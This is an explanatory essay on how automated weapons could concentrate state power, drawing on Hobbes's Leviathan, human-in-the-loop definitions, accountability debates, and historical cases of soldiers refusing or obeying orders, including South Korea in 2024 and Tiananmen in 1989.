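# Automated lethal force and the concentration of state power

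## What is an automated Leviathan state?

An automated Leviathan is a state that uses force mainly through machines and that the people it governs can no longer restrain. The name comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued for a sovereign with final judgment on war and punishment. The term describes a feared outcome, not an established school of thought. The fear is that a ruler, or a small circle around one, could order killing without needing soldiers to agree and without answering to a legislature, a court or the public. A state must meet both parts of the definition, so the term excludes a country whose parliament can ground its army of drones, as well as a tyranny that relies on infantry.

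*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) uses "AI Leviathan" for a group of AIs that cooperate to stop any one AI from exploiting the rest. In *The new Leviathan is an autonomous digital machine* (Szymon Wróbel, 2021), the new Leviathan is a digital economy whose ruling class owns the algorithms. Neither sense concerns who commands a state's armed force.

Suppose a president has cancelled an election, fifty thousand people fill the square outside his palace, and he orders the army to clear it with live ammunition. The order goes to a battalion of six hundred, passing from the minister to a general, a colonel, captains, sergeants and finally the soldiers with the rifles. Anyone along that line can balk. The colonel may ask for the order in writing. A captain may report that his trucks will not start. Soldiers may fire over people's heads, go home, or join the crowd,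 where some have relatives. The president needs many of these people to comply, and he cannot be sure beforehand that they will.

Now suppose the same order goes to a machine force of four hundred armed drones and ground vehicles, with a few dozen technicians who keep them running and one office that holds the codes. The only people who could still stop the killing are those technicians, anyone who wrote a limit into the software in advance, and anyone who could threaten the president with consequences afterwards. The example is invented, and real machines may be less dependable.

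### Three versions of the claim

The events in the square can go wrong in three different ways, and arguments about military AI often run them together.

In the obedience version, the machines do exactly what the president orders, and no soldiers or police are in a position to refuse, delay or evade an order, openly or secretly. The other checks on him still exist in law. Everybody knows who gave the order, so the legislature can impeach him and a court can convict him. But somebody then has to arrest him while he still controls the machines.

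In the delegation version, nobody has to give a murderous order. A president puts a system in charge of guarding the palace, and it opens fire within seconds when a crowd surging against the fence matches a pattern it treats as an attack. Or a general approves forty recommended strikes in a few minutes, with no means of judging any of them. Delegation removes the check of officials' judgment, such as that of the legal adviser who would have objected or the minister who would have threatened to resign. It also weakens the checks from courts and legislatures, which can afterwards find people who signed things but nobody who weighed the decision. The usual argument for delegation is speed. In a June 2026 article carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reported that the US military's revised targeting doctrine contains a warning that the pace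 of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

In the secrecy version, officials still decide, perhaps with great care. The president and two advisers choose by name whom the drones will shoot, under a secret programme, and the crowd knows only that some people fell. Legislators, judges, journalists and voters can no longer act as a check, because they cannot object to what they cannot discover. States kept secrets long before they had computers, but automation leaves fewer witnesses, and a few dozen technicians are easier to watch than six hundred soldiers, who can talk. However, machines can keep records, and soldiers often protect one another. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. A machine's log could be better evidence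 than soldiers' reports, provided that someone outside the government can get hold of it.

The obedience and delegation versions conflict more than their joint use suggests. The obedience version assumes that the machines reliably do what the ruler wants, which means the ruler is deciding, while the delegation version assumes that nobody really is. Evidence that AI weapons behave unpredictably therefore strengthens the worry about delegation and weakens the worry about perfect obedience. One state could still have both problems, because killing by the state involves several decisions, and different people or systems may make each of them.

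### Levels of decision, and the human "loop"

Lethal decision authority is the power to decide on deadly force, and it exists on at least four levels. A head of government or a legislature decides to go to war. Ministers and senior commanders approve a campaign, including its aims, its area, the kinds of target and the acceptable harm to civilians. Someone lower in the chain of command chooses a specific target, such as a building or a person. Finally, someone releases the weapon. In the square, the president's order for live fire covers the first two levels, and the battalion chooses the targets and fires.

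Military writers describe a person's place in such a decision by reference to a "loop". A person is in the loop if nothing happens until they act. A person on the loop watches a system that goes ahead unless they intervene. When the person is out of the loop, the system completes the step without human involvement. The terms were first used for weapons and fit the two lower levels best, but they also apply fairly well to the higher levels.

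| Level of decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to war | Leaders decide, perhaps after reading a machine's forecast | A system begins a response and leaders can halt it | An automated defence strikes back and so starts a war |
| Approving a campaign | Commanders set the aims, area and limits | Software starts and adjusts operations while staff monitor it | Software sets and revises the plan by itself |
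| Choosing a target | A person picks or approves each target | The system picks and a person can veto | The system picks and nobody sees the choice beforehand |
| Releasing the weapon | A person fires | The system fires unless a person stops it | The system fires |

If the person supervising a weapon does nothing, the strike goes ahead when that person is "on" the loop but not when they are "in" it. Quiet ways of refusing, such as stalling, losing the paperwork or looking the other way, therefore work only in the loop. On the loop, a supervisor who wants to refuse has to step in before the strike happens. Suppose a system picks a target every twenty seconds and a supervisor needs two minutes to check one. She can check one in six, and the other five strikes go ahead unchecked. If she were in the loop at the same pace, the unchecked targets would pile up on her screen, and her commander would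 soon ask about them. Missile defence already has this problem. *Warfare* gives the examples of the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which may permit human control but operate far faster than any person can monitor and react.

Requiring a human in the loop also does not address the obedience version taken alone. The president in the palace would meet that requirement himself, as would a loyal operator who approves every shot for a hundred machines. Human control guards against decisions that nobody makes, but it does not restore the ruler's old need for the cooperation of many people, most of whom he had never met.

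Official vocabulary makes it hard to tell which arrangement a government has. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023); a homing missile that locks on after launch is one example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates this category with a human in the loop, and the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" category with a human on the loop. The entry in *Warfare*, however, treats "semi-autonomous" as another name for on the loop. A minister who assures a parliament that a weapon is semi-autonomous could therefore mean that a human is in the loop or only on it.

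The phrase "specific target group" is even more open to interpretation. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the formation as a target has meaningfully chosen them. A crowd scatters faster than a tank formation, and "the armed men by the north gate" is less precise than most descriptions an army would use in battle.

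A weapon's design does not determine its operator's role. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the weapon and can intervene. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. A government can change that kind of requirement by issuing a new rule.

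American policy does not require a person in the loop. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. Campaigners ask for more, which they call meaningful human control. They say a person should have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack rather than merely approve it. That term also has no agreed definition.

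### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes the decisions. Autonomous weapons differ from these drones in that the person who activates one may not know which target it will hit, or when or where.

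A group of government experts has spent years defining lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Their draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target, which matters for the example of the square. A president who tells the machines to shoot anyone carrying a weapon within two hundred metres of the fence has set such parameters, but the machines still select the people they shoot. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final set of elements by consensus, their chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements,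 which are not binding law, include a characterisation of these weapons and a requirement of human judgment and control.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action but leaves the formal decision to a person. Most public debate concerns the use of these systems against battlefield targets. In *Computer says, “war”?*, the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026) focus on the decision to go to war and describe two ways existing AI could play a part in it. Automated self-defence could start a conflict without a human decision, for instance when underwater or aerial drones from two navies react to each other, or when a system responds to a cyberattack on its own. Alternatively, decision-support systems could give leaders predictions and recommendations while the leaders still make the final decision.

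Even that arrangement worries Erskine and Miller, who fear that those in power will be tempted to hand over responsibility. People tend to trust and follow what a computer produces, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and fluent language models encourage them to mistake statistical prediction for reasoned judgment. This is an argument about likely behaviour rather than a measurement of what cabinets have done, and a stubborn leader may well ignore the software. Still, it shows that a state could ban every autonomous weapon and slide into the delegation version anyway.

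In the obedience version, the relative importance of the two technologies is reversed. Decision-support software can recommend shooting, but someone must still be willing to fire, so the software alone leaves the battalion able to refuse. Only weapons that need few or no people to operate them remove that ability.

### What accountability requires

An official is accountable to people only when he has a duty to explain his decisions to them and they have the power to impose a consequence for those decisions, such as dismissal, prosecution or defeat at an election.

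In the obedience version, a shooting is easy to explain because the president ordered it, but no one can hold him to account. In the delegation version, it is unclear who is responsible. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, and the officer who switched the system on may not have intended or foreseen the deaths. *Warfare* replies that a human chose to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool. This argument works better against a commander who knew what the system was likely to do than in cases where its behaviour was unpredictable. The same entry concedes that blaming the original decision-maker in those cases may seem unfair.

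*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, goes further and denies that the technology creates any gap in accountability. It argues that AI continues a long history, from artillery to bombing and precision missiles, in which armed forces have put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that any gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. If this is right, a legislature can insist on named, answerable officials. This is less reassuring where the ruler controls the institutions, because he gains from leaving the gap open.

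Diplomats have tried to close this gap with a principle. *Box V* (2026), a statement to UN experts that March by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed a line in the experts' draft under which no one can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Such a rule settles where blame should fall, but it gives nobody the means to find the facts or act on them. American targeting doctrine has the same limitation. According to NDTV, the revised text makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use, and also describes a future move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Although it is unclassified, the public can read only the 2018 edition.

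## What did Hobbes say about the sovereign's power over life and death?

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave the sovereign, who could be one person or an assembly, a power to kill that no subject could lawfully punish or even call unjust. He left subjects and soldiers a few liberties against that power, and he assumed throughout that human beings would do the sovereign's killing. He wrote the book as an argument for peace and published it during the English Civil War, just after the Thirty Years War.

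### From fear to the covenant

In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Two people who want the same field can therefore both hope to get it, and each knows that the other may be planning an attack. The safest course is to attack first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Even someone who would rather leave others alone has to attack first, because some neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake.

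War in this sense includes any time when people know that others are ready to attack. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. In these conditions nobody plants, builds or trades, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". He did not believe the whole world had ever lived like this. His evidence was the conduct of people in civil wars, a crude picture of Native American life, and the behaviour of kings, who point guns at each other's frontiers because nobody rules over them.

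Hobbes argues in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, that promises alone cannot end such a war, because a promise that nobody enforces is only words. A small band gives little security, since a few extra men on the other side will decide the fight. A large crowd in which everyone follows their own judgment can lose to a few who agree. So everyone must covenant with everyone else to authorise one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same.

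For Hobbes, authorising someone means taking responsibility for what they do, roughly as a client answers for what an agent signs. Each subject becomes the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace and safety, and the sovereign may use the strength of them all. Hobbes also allows a sovereign to gain power by force, which he calls acquisition. A conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey, and they become his subjects.

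### Why the sovereign cannot be unjust

The sovereign promises nothing in return. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes explains that before the covenant the people are not yet a single party that anyone could make a contract with. If the sovereign had made a separate bargain with each of them, no judge could settle a dispute over whether he had kept it, and they would be back to fighting. Since he has made no covenant with his subjects, he cannot forfeit his power by breaking one. Because every subject is the author of the sovereign's acts, a subject who complains of injury by him is complaining about himself. The sovereign can still commit what Hobbes calls iniquity, an offence against the law of nature, but he answers for that only to God.

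In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes discusses the biblical King David, who had Uriah, an innocent man, killed by ordering his commander to abandon Uriah in battle. Hobbes says that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury, since Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased. Hobbes lets a subject sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a penalty when the sovereign relies on an existing law, though the sovereign appoints the judges, but not when the sovereign relies on his power. The subject therefore has no means of holding him to account for a killing.

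The sovereign's rights include deciding on war and peace, commanding the armed forces, raising money, judging disputes and punishing. Hobbes thought these rights work only together. A ruler who gives away the army cannot enforce his courts' judgments, and a ruler who gives away taxation cannot pay the army. He blamed the Civil War on a widespread belief that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons. Chapter 29, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Common-Wealth*, opens by claiming that when a state collapses from internal disorder, people are at fault as its makers and not as its material, meaning that they designed it badly. Hobbes also worried about large corporations, which he described as lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man", a passage quoted in Bryan Appleyard's review *Leviathan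 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023). He would presumably have had the same worry about an army that needed a company's permission to fly its drones.

Hobbes's prediction about divided power has held up poorly. The United States has split control of war, money and judgment between separate bodies for more than two centuries, with one civil war. His remark about armies has held up better: "the command of the militia, without other institution, maketh him that hath it sovereign" (*Leviathan*, modern-spelling edition). The president who cancelled an election and ordered the square cleared may not be the sovereign. If an assembly is sovereign, he is only its general, and Hobbes's rules about obedience protect the assembly from him. But if he keeps control of the armed force, that control makes him sovereign, and he may find it easier to keep control of machines than of a battalion.

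Hobbes knew that people would object to living at the mercy of one man's passions. He replied that civil war is far worse, an answer that John Locke later attacked. He added that rulers gain nothing from weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. The second reply depends on how armies worked in 1651, when a king needed healthy men to fight and prosperous ones to fund the army. A ruler with automated weapons may still need the money but can do without most of the men, so automation removes part of Hobbes's case for trusting an unlimited sovereign.

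### What subjects and soldiers may refuse

In Chapter 21, Hobbes distinguishes between letting someone kill and agreeing to do the killing. A subject has in effect told the sovereign, "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please", but has not promised to kill himself or his fellow when told to. Hobbes derives several limits on obedience from this distinction and from the purpose of the state.

Hobbes held that a man may always resist those who come to kill him, even if a court has justly condemned him, because nobody can give up the right to defend their own body. Nobody else may resist on his behalf, whether he is guilty or innocent. However, people who already face death for rebellion may band together to save their lives, until the sovereign offers them a pardon. Automation doesn't remove this right, but it makes it much less useful. A condemned man can plead with a guard, bribe him or knock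 him down, but he can only run for cover from an armed drone. The fifty thousand people in the square could rightfully defend themselves together, but they would have nobody within reach to fight or persuade.

Hobbes held that a man whom the sovereign orders to fight may refuse without injustice if he supplies a capable substitute. Someone who runs from a battle out of fear is a coward but has done nothing unjust, though the sovereign may still put him to death. A man who enlists or takes the army's money loses the excuse of fear and may not run without his captain's permission. When the defence of the state needs everyone who can carry a weapon, everyone must serve.

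*Liberty of Subjects*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, presents the soldier's problem as a small game. Each entry ranks the outcome for one soldier, from first (best) to fourth (worst).

| | The rest of the army runs | The rest of the army fights |
|---|---|---|
| He runs | 3rd | 1st |
| He fights | 4th | 2nd |

Each soldier is better off running, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the army dissolves and each man gets his third choice, although they could all have had their second by standing firm. The notes rank attacking and waiting in the state of nature the same way, so an army close to panic is a small version of the condition the state was supposed to rescue people from. Enlistment, pay and the threat of execution are ways of changing these rankings.

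A machine does not face this choice. It has no life to protect, and on Hobbes's account it has no obligations, because every obligation comes from some act of the person who owes it. Replacing soldiers with machines removes the soldiers' liberty to refuse. Most of the technicians who remain have enlisted or taken pay, and Hobbes allows such people the least liberty to refuse.

The rule about substitutes, however, favours the frightened conscript. A drone that can do his job is surely a sufficient soldier, so he does not desert by sending it in his place. But the same drone could also replace him if he were ordered to shoot his neighbours, an order he might have refused.

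Hobbes would probably have given little moral support to a soldier who refused that order. The liberty to refuse ends where refusal would defeat the purpose of the state, which is peace at home and defence against enemies. A soldier could argue that holding fire on a peaceful crowd defeats neither, but chapter 18 of *Leviathan* makes the sovereign, not the soldier, the judge of what peace requires. Having enlisted also weakens the soldier's claim to refuse. The restraint on the ruler was mostly practical, because frightened or disgusted men sometimes disobey, whatever they have promised.

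The last limit is that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign has the power to protect them. Once an enemy overruns a province or the ruler's forces desert, people may submit to whoever can keep them safe. A ruler who kills some innocent people may still meet this condition, because it depends on his ability to protect his subjects. If his forces cannot desert, he might go on meeting it long after almost everyone had turned against him.

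But Hobbes also says that a captive whom the victor keeps in chains, rather than trusting him with bodily freedom, has not submitted and may escape by any means. A population penned in by armed machines would resemble that prisoner and owe its captors nothing, though people who went about their business under the machines' watch would probably count as subjects.

### The state as an artificial man

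In the Introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why a watch, which moves by springs and wheels, should not have an artificial life, since the heart is only a spring and the joints are only wheels. He says that people have gone further and made an artificial man, the state, out of themselves. It is larger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, counsellors are its memory, and equity and laws are its reason and will. Reward and punishment are its nerves, because the sovereign uses them to move every part to its duty.

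In an automated force, signals would replace the rewards and punishments that Hobbes called the nerves of the commonwealth. To get a colonel to act, a ruler has to maintain his hope of promotion and his fear of a court martial, whereas a drone acts when someone sends it a signal.

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) describes Hobbes's state as a machine built from living human beings who join in willingly. It is designed to work whoever is in charge, even fools. Runciman calls it an artificial agent rather than an artificial intelligence, because Hobbes describes it as able to move, like a watch, but never credits it with an intelligence of its own. It acts on a scale no individual can match. States of this kind date from the seventeenth century and modern corporations from the eighteenth and nineteenth, so people lived among powerful artificial agents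 long before anyone built a computer.

Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation*, an excerpt from a book chapter, takes the opposite view, that Hobbes described the literal construction of an artificial intelligence. Hobbes did treat reasoning as a kind of calculation, and he gave his artificial man a reason and a will. Runciman passes over that detail quickly, but his reading still fits the text better. In chapter 17 the subjects submit their judgments to the sovereign's, and the sovereign is a person or an assembly that votes, so human beings do the thinking.

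If Runciman is right, software that chooses whom to kill would add something that Hobbes's state never had. Runciman observes that states have so far been unable to escape their human make-up entirely, and that thinking machines may change this. The critic Blake Smith, reviewing the book for the *Literary Review*, draws the more hopeful lesson that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI, though this would hardly reassure people whose own state had used AI against them.

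### Hobbes as a theorist of drone violence

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whose *Drone Theory* (2015) is the starting point for Bradley's essay *Deadly Force*, saw a contradiction in Hobbes's social contract. Citizens obey the sovereign in peacetime because he protects their lives, but in war he orders them to risk their lives. Drones appear to remove this contradiction because the state can kill its enemies without risking its own citizens' lives.

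The contradiction is sharper in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom Chamayou also uses, than in Hobbes. Rousseau wrote that a citizen ought to die when the ruler tells him that the state needs it, whereas Hobbes had already allowed subjects to send a substitute soldier or to avoid battle out of fear.

Bradley argues that Chamayou focused too much on war. Hobbes's subjects have authorised the sovereign to kill them in peacetime too, whether or not they are guilty. Bradley also discusses Hobbes's example of ancient Athens, whose citizens banished powerful men for the harm they might do, without asking what crime they had committed. He sees this as an early form of the reasoning behind drone strikes on people whom an algorithm marks as future threats. He concludes that Hobbes was "something close to the first drone theorist".

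His modern case is from Dallas in July 2016, where Micah Xavier Johnson shot dead five police officers and injured nine other people at a Black Lives Matter protest. After two hours of failed negotiation, the police killed him with a pound of explosive carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said that any other option would have put officers in grave danger. Many legal experts thought the killing was lawful because American law lets police use deadly force against a serious threat, largely regardless of the weapon.

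The case shows how easily police can use a military machine at home, but it is poor evidence about automation. The police chief made the decision, an officer worked the controls, and everyone knew who was responsible. Bradley's boldest claim, that a state killing is really a kind of suicide because the victim authorised it, also conflicts with chapter 21, where Hobbes separated permission to kill me from a promise to kill myself and let the victim fight back. Other scholars disagree about what Hobbes's theory implies for drones. According to Bradley, Ian Shaw (2016) treats military drones as the logical conclusion of Hobbes's artificial sovereign, while Christopher Trigg (2018) finds in Hobbes the basis for a critique of drone warfare.

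### Is "automated Leviathan" a fair use of Hobbes?

As far as the sovereign's rights go, Hobbes recommended a ruler whom subjects cannot lawfully restrain. He also compared the state to clockwork on the first page of *Leviathan*. In his account, a ruler can become sovereign without an election or a founding assembly. A general who subdued a country with drones and spared those who submitted would be a sovereign by acquisition, provided that he then protected them.

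The name fits the sovereign's strength less well. Chapter 17 gives him "the strength and means of them all", and he has no other source of power. The 1651 frontispiece shows a giant whose body is made of people. Hobbes could give this figure unlimited rights partly because its power would always depend on those people. The rough equality of chapter 13 applies to rulers too, since a king has to sleep and any of his guards could kill him. Hobbes never had to consider whether his argument would hold for an automated Leviathan, which would keep the same rights while needing far fewer people.

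Hobbes saw that a ruler's rights would not make armed men obey. In *Behemoth*, his later history of the Civil War, one speaker asks who will force the army to obey if the army is what forces everyone else.

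## Why have rulers needed the people who carry arms?

Hobbes's speaker was thinking of the trained bands, London's militia, which had fought for Parliament against the king, and the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's household infantry, who had killed Sultan Osman II in 1622. Although Hobbes is known for founding the state on fear, he did not think fear alone could keep an army obedient. Setting a second force to watch the first would raise the same question again, and the dialogue's answer is education. If the universities taught that obeying the law is a duty, preachers and gentlemen would spread the doctrine, and men would be obedient before they were armed.

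About a century earlier, a French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, had made a bolder claim. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* asks how one man, often a feeble one, can mistreat a million. He argues that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he must borrow from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. They don't need to attack him, because if they stopped supporting him, he would fall like a huge statue that had lost its pedestal.

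La Boétie's advice to stop obeying has an obvious gap, because a peasant who stops alone gets a beating. He is more convincing on why people go on serving. He blames habit and public entertainments, but his main explanation is profit. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred others profit under them, and those six hundred put six thousand more into posts in the provinces and the treasury. By his account, almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would want to be free of it. He thinks palace guards are little protection. He says they turn away the shabby and unarmed but not the well-armed plotter, and he claims that Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by their guards.

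On this account, the president who wants the square cleared depends on a general with an estate, on a colonel whose brother runs the customs house, and on the customs house itself. If he replaced the battalion, he would still need most of the six thousand.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed always have the greater force, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor, who might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". Hume meant beliefs about whether a government is useful, whether it has a right to rule and who has a right to property. He treated fear as secondary because a tyrant can do little harm by his own strength. People who fear him expect others to carry out his threats, so his power rests partly on "the presumed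 opinion of others". A soldier who hates the ruler may still obey an order to shoot because he assumes that the rest of his company will. Hannah Arendt later argued that only robot soldiers could free rulers from depending on other people in this way.

### How officers choose sides in a coup

Coups test these claims, since armed men have to choose between a ruler and his rivals within hours. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sees a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, and so acts on a guess about them. Singh rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers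 back the side they prefer.

| | Most other units join the coup | Most other units stay loyal |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | He keeps his post and may gain a better one | He faces a court martial |
| He stays loyal | The new rulers purge him | He keeps his post |

In the game about fleeing soldiers, each man did better by running, whatever the others did. This commander's best choice depends on what the other officers do, because he wants to be on the winning side. The officers he is trying to predict want that too. The same officers with the same opinions could nearly all join, or nearly all stay loyal, depending on what they expect of each other.

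Refusing to fire on a crowd works in a similar way. Suppose a colonel expects ten years in prison if he refuses and most other units obey, five years if he obeys but most of them refuse and the president falls, and no punishment otherwise. If he cares only about avoiding prison, he should refuse when he puts the chance of a general refusal above two in three, because refusing then carries the shorter expected sentence. His conscience may lead him to refuse at a lower chance, and a phone call from another colonel may convince him that the chance is already high enough.

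Plotters therefore try to control information. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that they must first create doubt about whether the government is in charge and then announce on air that they have already won. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, historian Danny Orbach's 2017 review of Singh's book, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They said they considered their own interests and their responsibility for their men, and sided with the likely winner. Generals have an advantage because they can use their rank and connections to make victory look certain. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) also found that coups from the top of the hierarchy were much more likely to succeed than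 those from the lower and middle ranks.

In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force in Moscow than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread reports that officers and soldiers were abandoning the coup in large numbers. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment. This belief was enough to stop them, whether or not it was correct.

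Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh dismisses belief too quickly, partly because seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In July 1944, German officers on both sides of the plot against Hitler assumed that the troops would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and the plotters lost support once the radio announced that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to crush the revolt. Turkish rebels in 2016 did seize a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Hume's theory helps reconcile these cases with Singh's, because officers guess what other officers will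 do partly from shared beliefs about who has the right to command.

The success rate of coups is a poor guide to how loyal armies are. In *When Coups Win*, an economics working paper, Francesco Capozza argues that the rate stays near one half because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. The rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept. A ruler with a thoroughly loyal army may never appear in the data, because nobody attempts a coup.

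### Defection during mass protests

The best-known figures on refusal come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. *Why Civil Resistance Works* also reports that nonviolent campaigns that won over members of the security forces were 46 times as likely to succeed as those that did not.

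The figure of 46 makes sense as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If it were a ratio of probabilities, campaigns without defections would have won at most once in 46 attempts, and they did much better than that. If a campaign without defections has a 20% chance of winning, its odds are one to four. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to one, or a chance of about 92%.

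However, much of the link between defections and success may exist because success causes defections. If soldiers join whichever side seems likely to win, a campaign close to victory will attract defectors whether or not it needs them. Knowing only that defections happened during a campaign doesn't tell us whether they came before or after it started to look likely to win. In Belgrade on 5 October 2000, many police stood aside for the crowds, but Slobodan Milošević had already lost an election and some commanders had spoken to the opposition in advance.

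The Philippines in February 1986 is better evidence that defection can cause success. The defence minister and a senior general mutinied with a few hundred men while Ferdinand Marcos still commanded most of the army. Huge crowds came out to shield them, and within two days a helicopter unit had changed sides. Each defection probably made the next one safer and victory more likely. If so, defection does contribute to success, but by much less than the figure of 46 suggests.

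### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and accused the opposition of working against the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

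Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the command that controls the airspace over Seoul, delayed clearance for the special forces' helicopters by about forty minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Police closed the Assembly's gates, but legislators climbed the fences while a crowd gathered and the cameras broadcast live. About 280 soldiers got into the grounds. Some broke windows and entered the main building, where staff piled furniture in the corridors and let off fire extinguishers. The soldiers pushed and scuffled, but they did not open fire or force their way into the chamber. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about half past four.

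Later testimony showed that some troops had not carried out their orders. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had received an order to bring legislators out, and that he told a unit on its way to the Assembly to wait before crossing a bridge over the Han river. Some counterintelligence troops on their way to the election commission loitered at rest stops and in a convenience store. Hardly anyone openly refused. A team from military intelligence did follow its orders, entering an election commission building within minutes of the declaration and photographing the servers.

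On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. Its ruling attributed the Assembly's quick decision to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties only passively. The soldiers' slowness gave legislators time to vote, and the vote gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave. Without a quorum, the troops in the corridor might have stayed until a more willing unit arrived.

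South Korean special forces had behaved differently in May 1980, when they killed protesters in Gwangju for Chun Doo-hwan, the general who had seized power. A court convicted Chun in 1996, and although he soon received a pardon, officers in 2024 knew that obeying a ruler could end in prison. A precedent like that makes obedience riskier for the colonel.

Yoon's bodyguards stayed loyal to him longer than the army did. On 3 January 2025 they blocked investigators who had come to arrest him, but twelve days later most of them stood aside. In January 2026 a court of first instance sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for offences that included obstructing his arrest. The following month the Seoul Central District Court, also ruling at first instance, sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to thirty years. Prosecutors also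 charged Kwak for sending his men to the Assembly.

### When the troops fired

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, received a spoken order to send his troops into Beijing, where student protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. He refused to lead them. In a recording of his court martial that surfaced online in November 2025, he says the protests needed a political solution. The army removed him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took command of his troops, who were among those that shot their way into the city on the night of 3 June. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to a few thousand.

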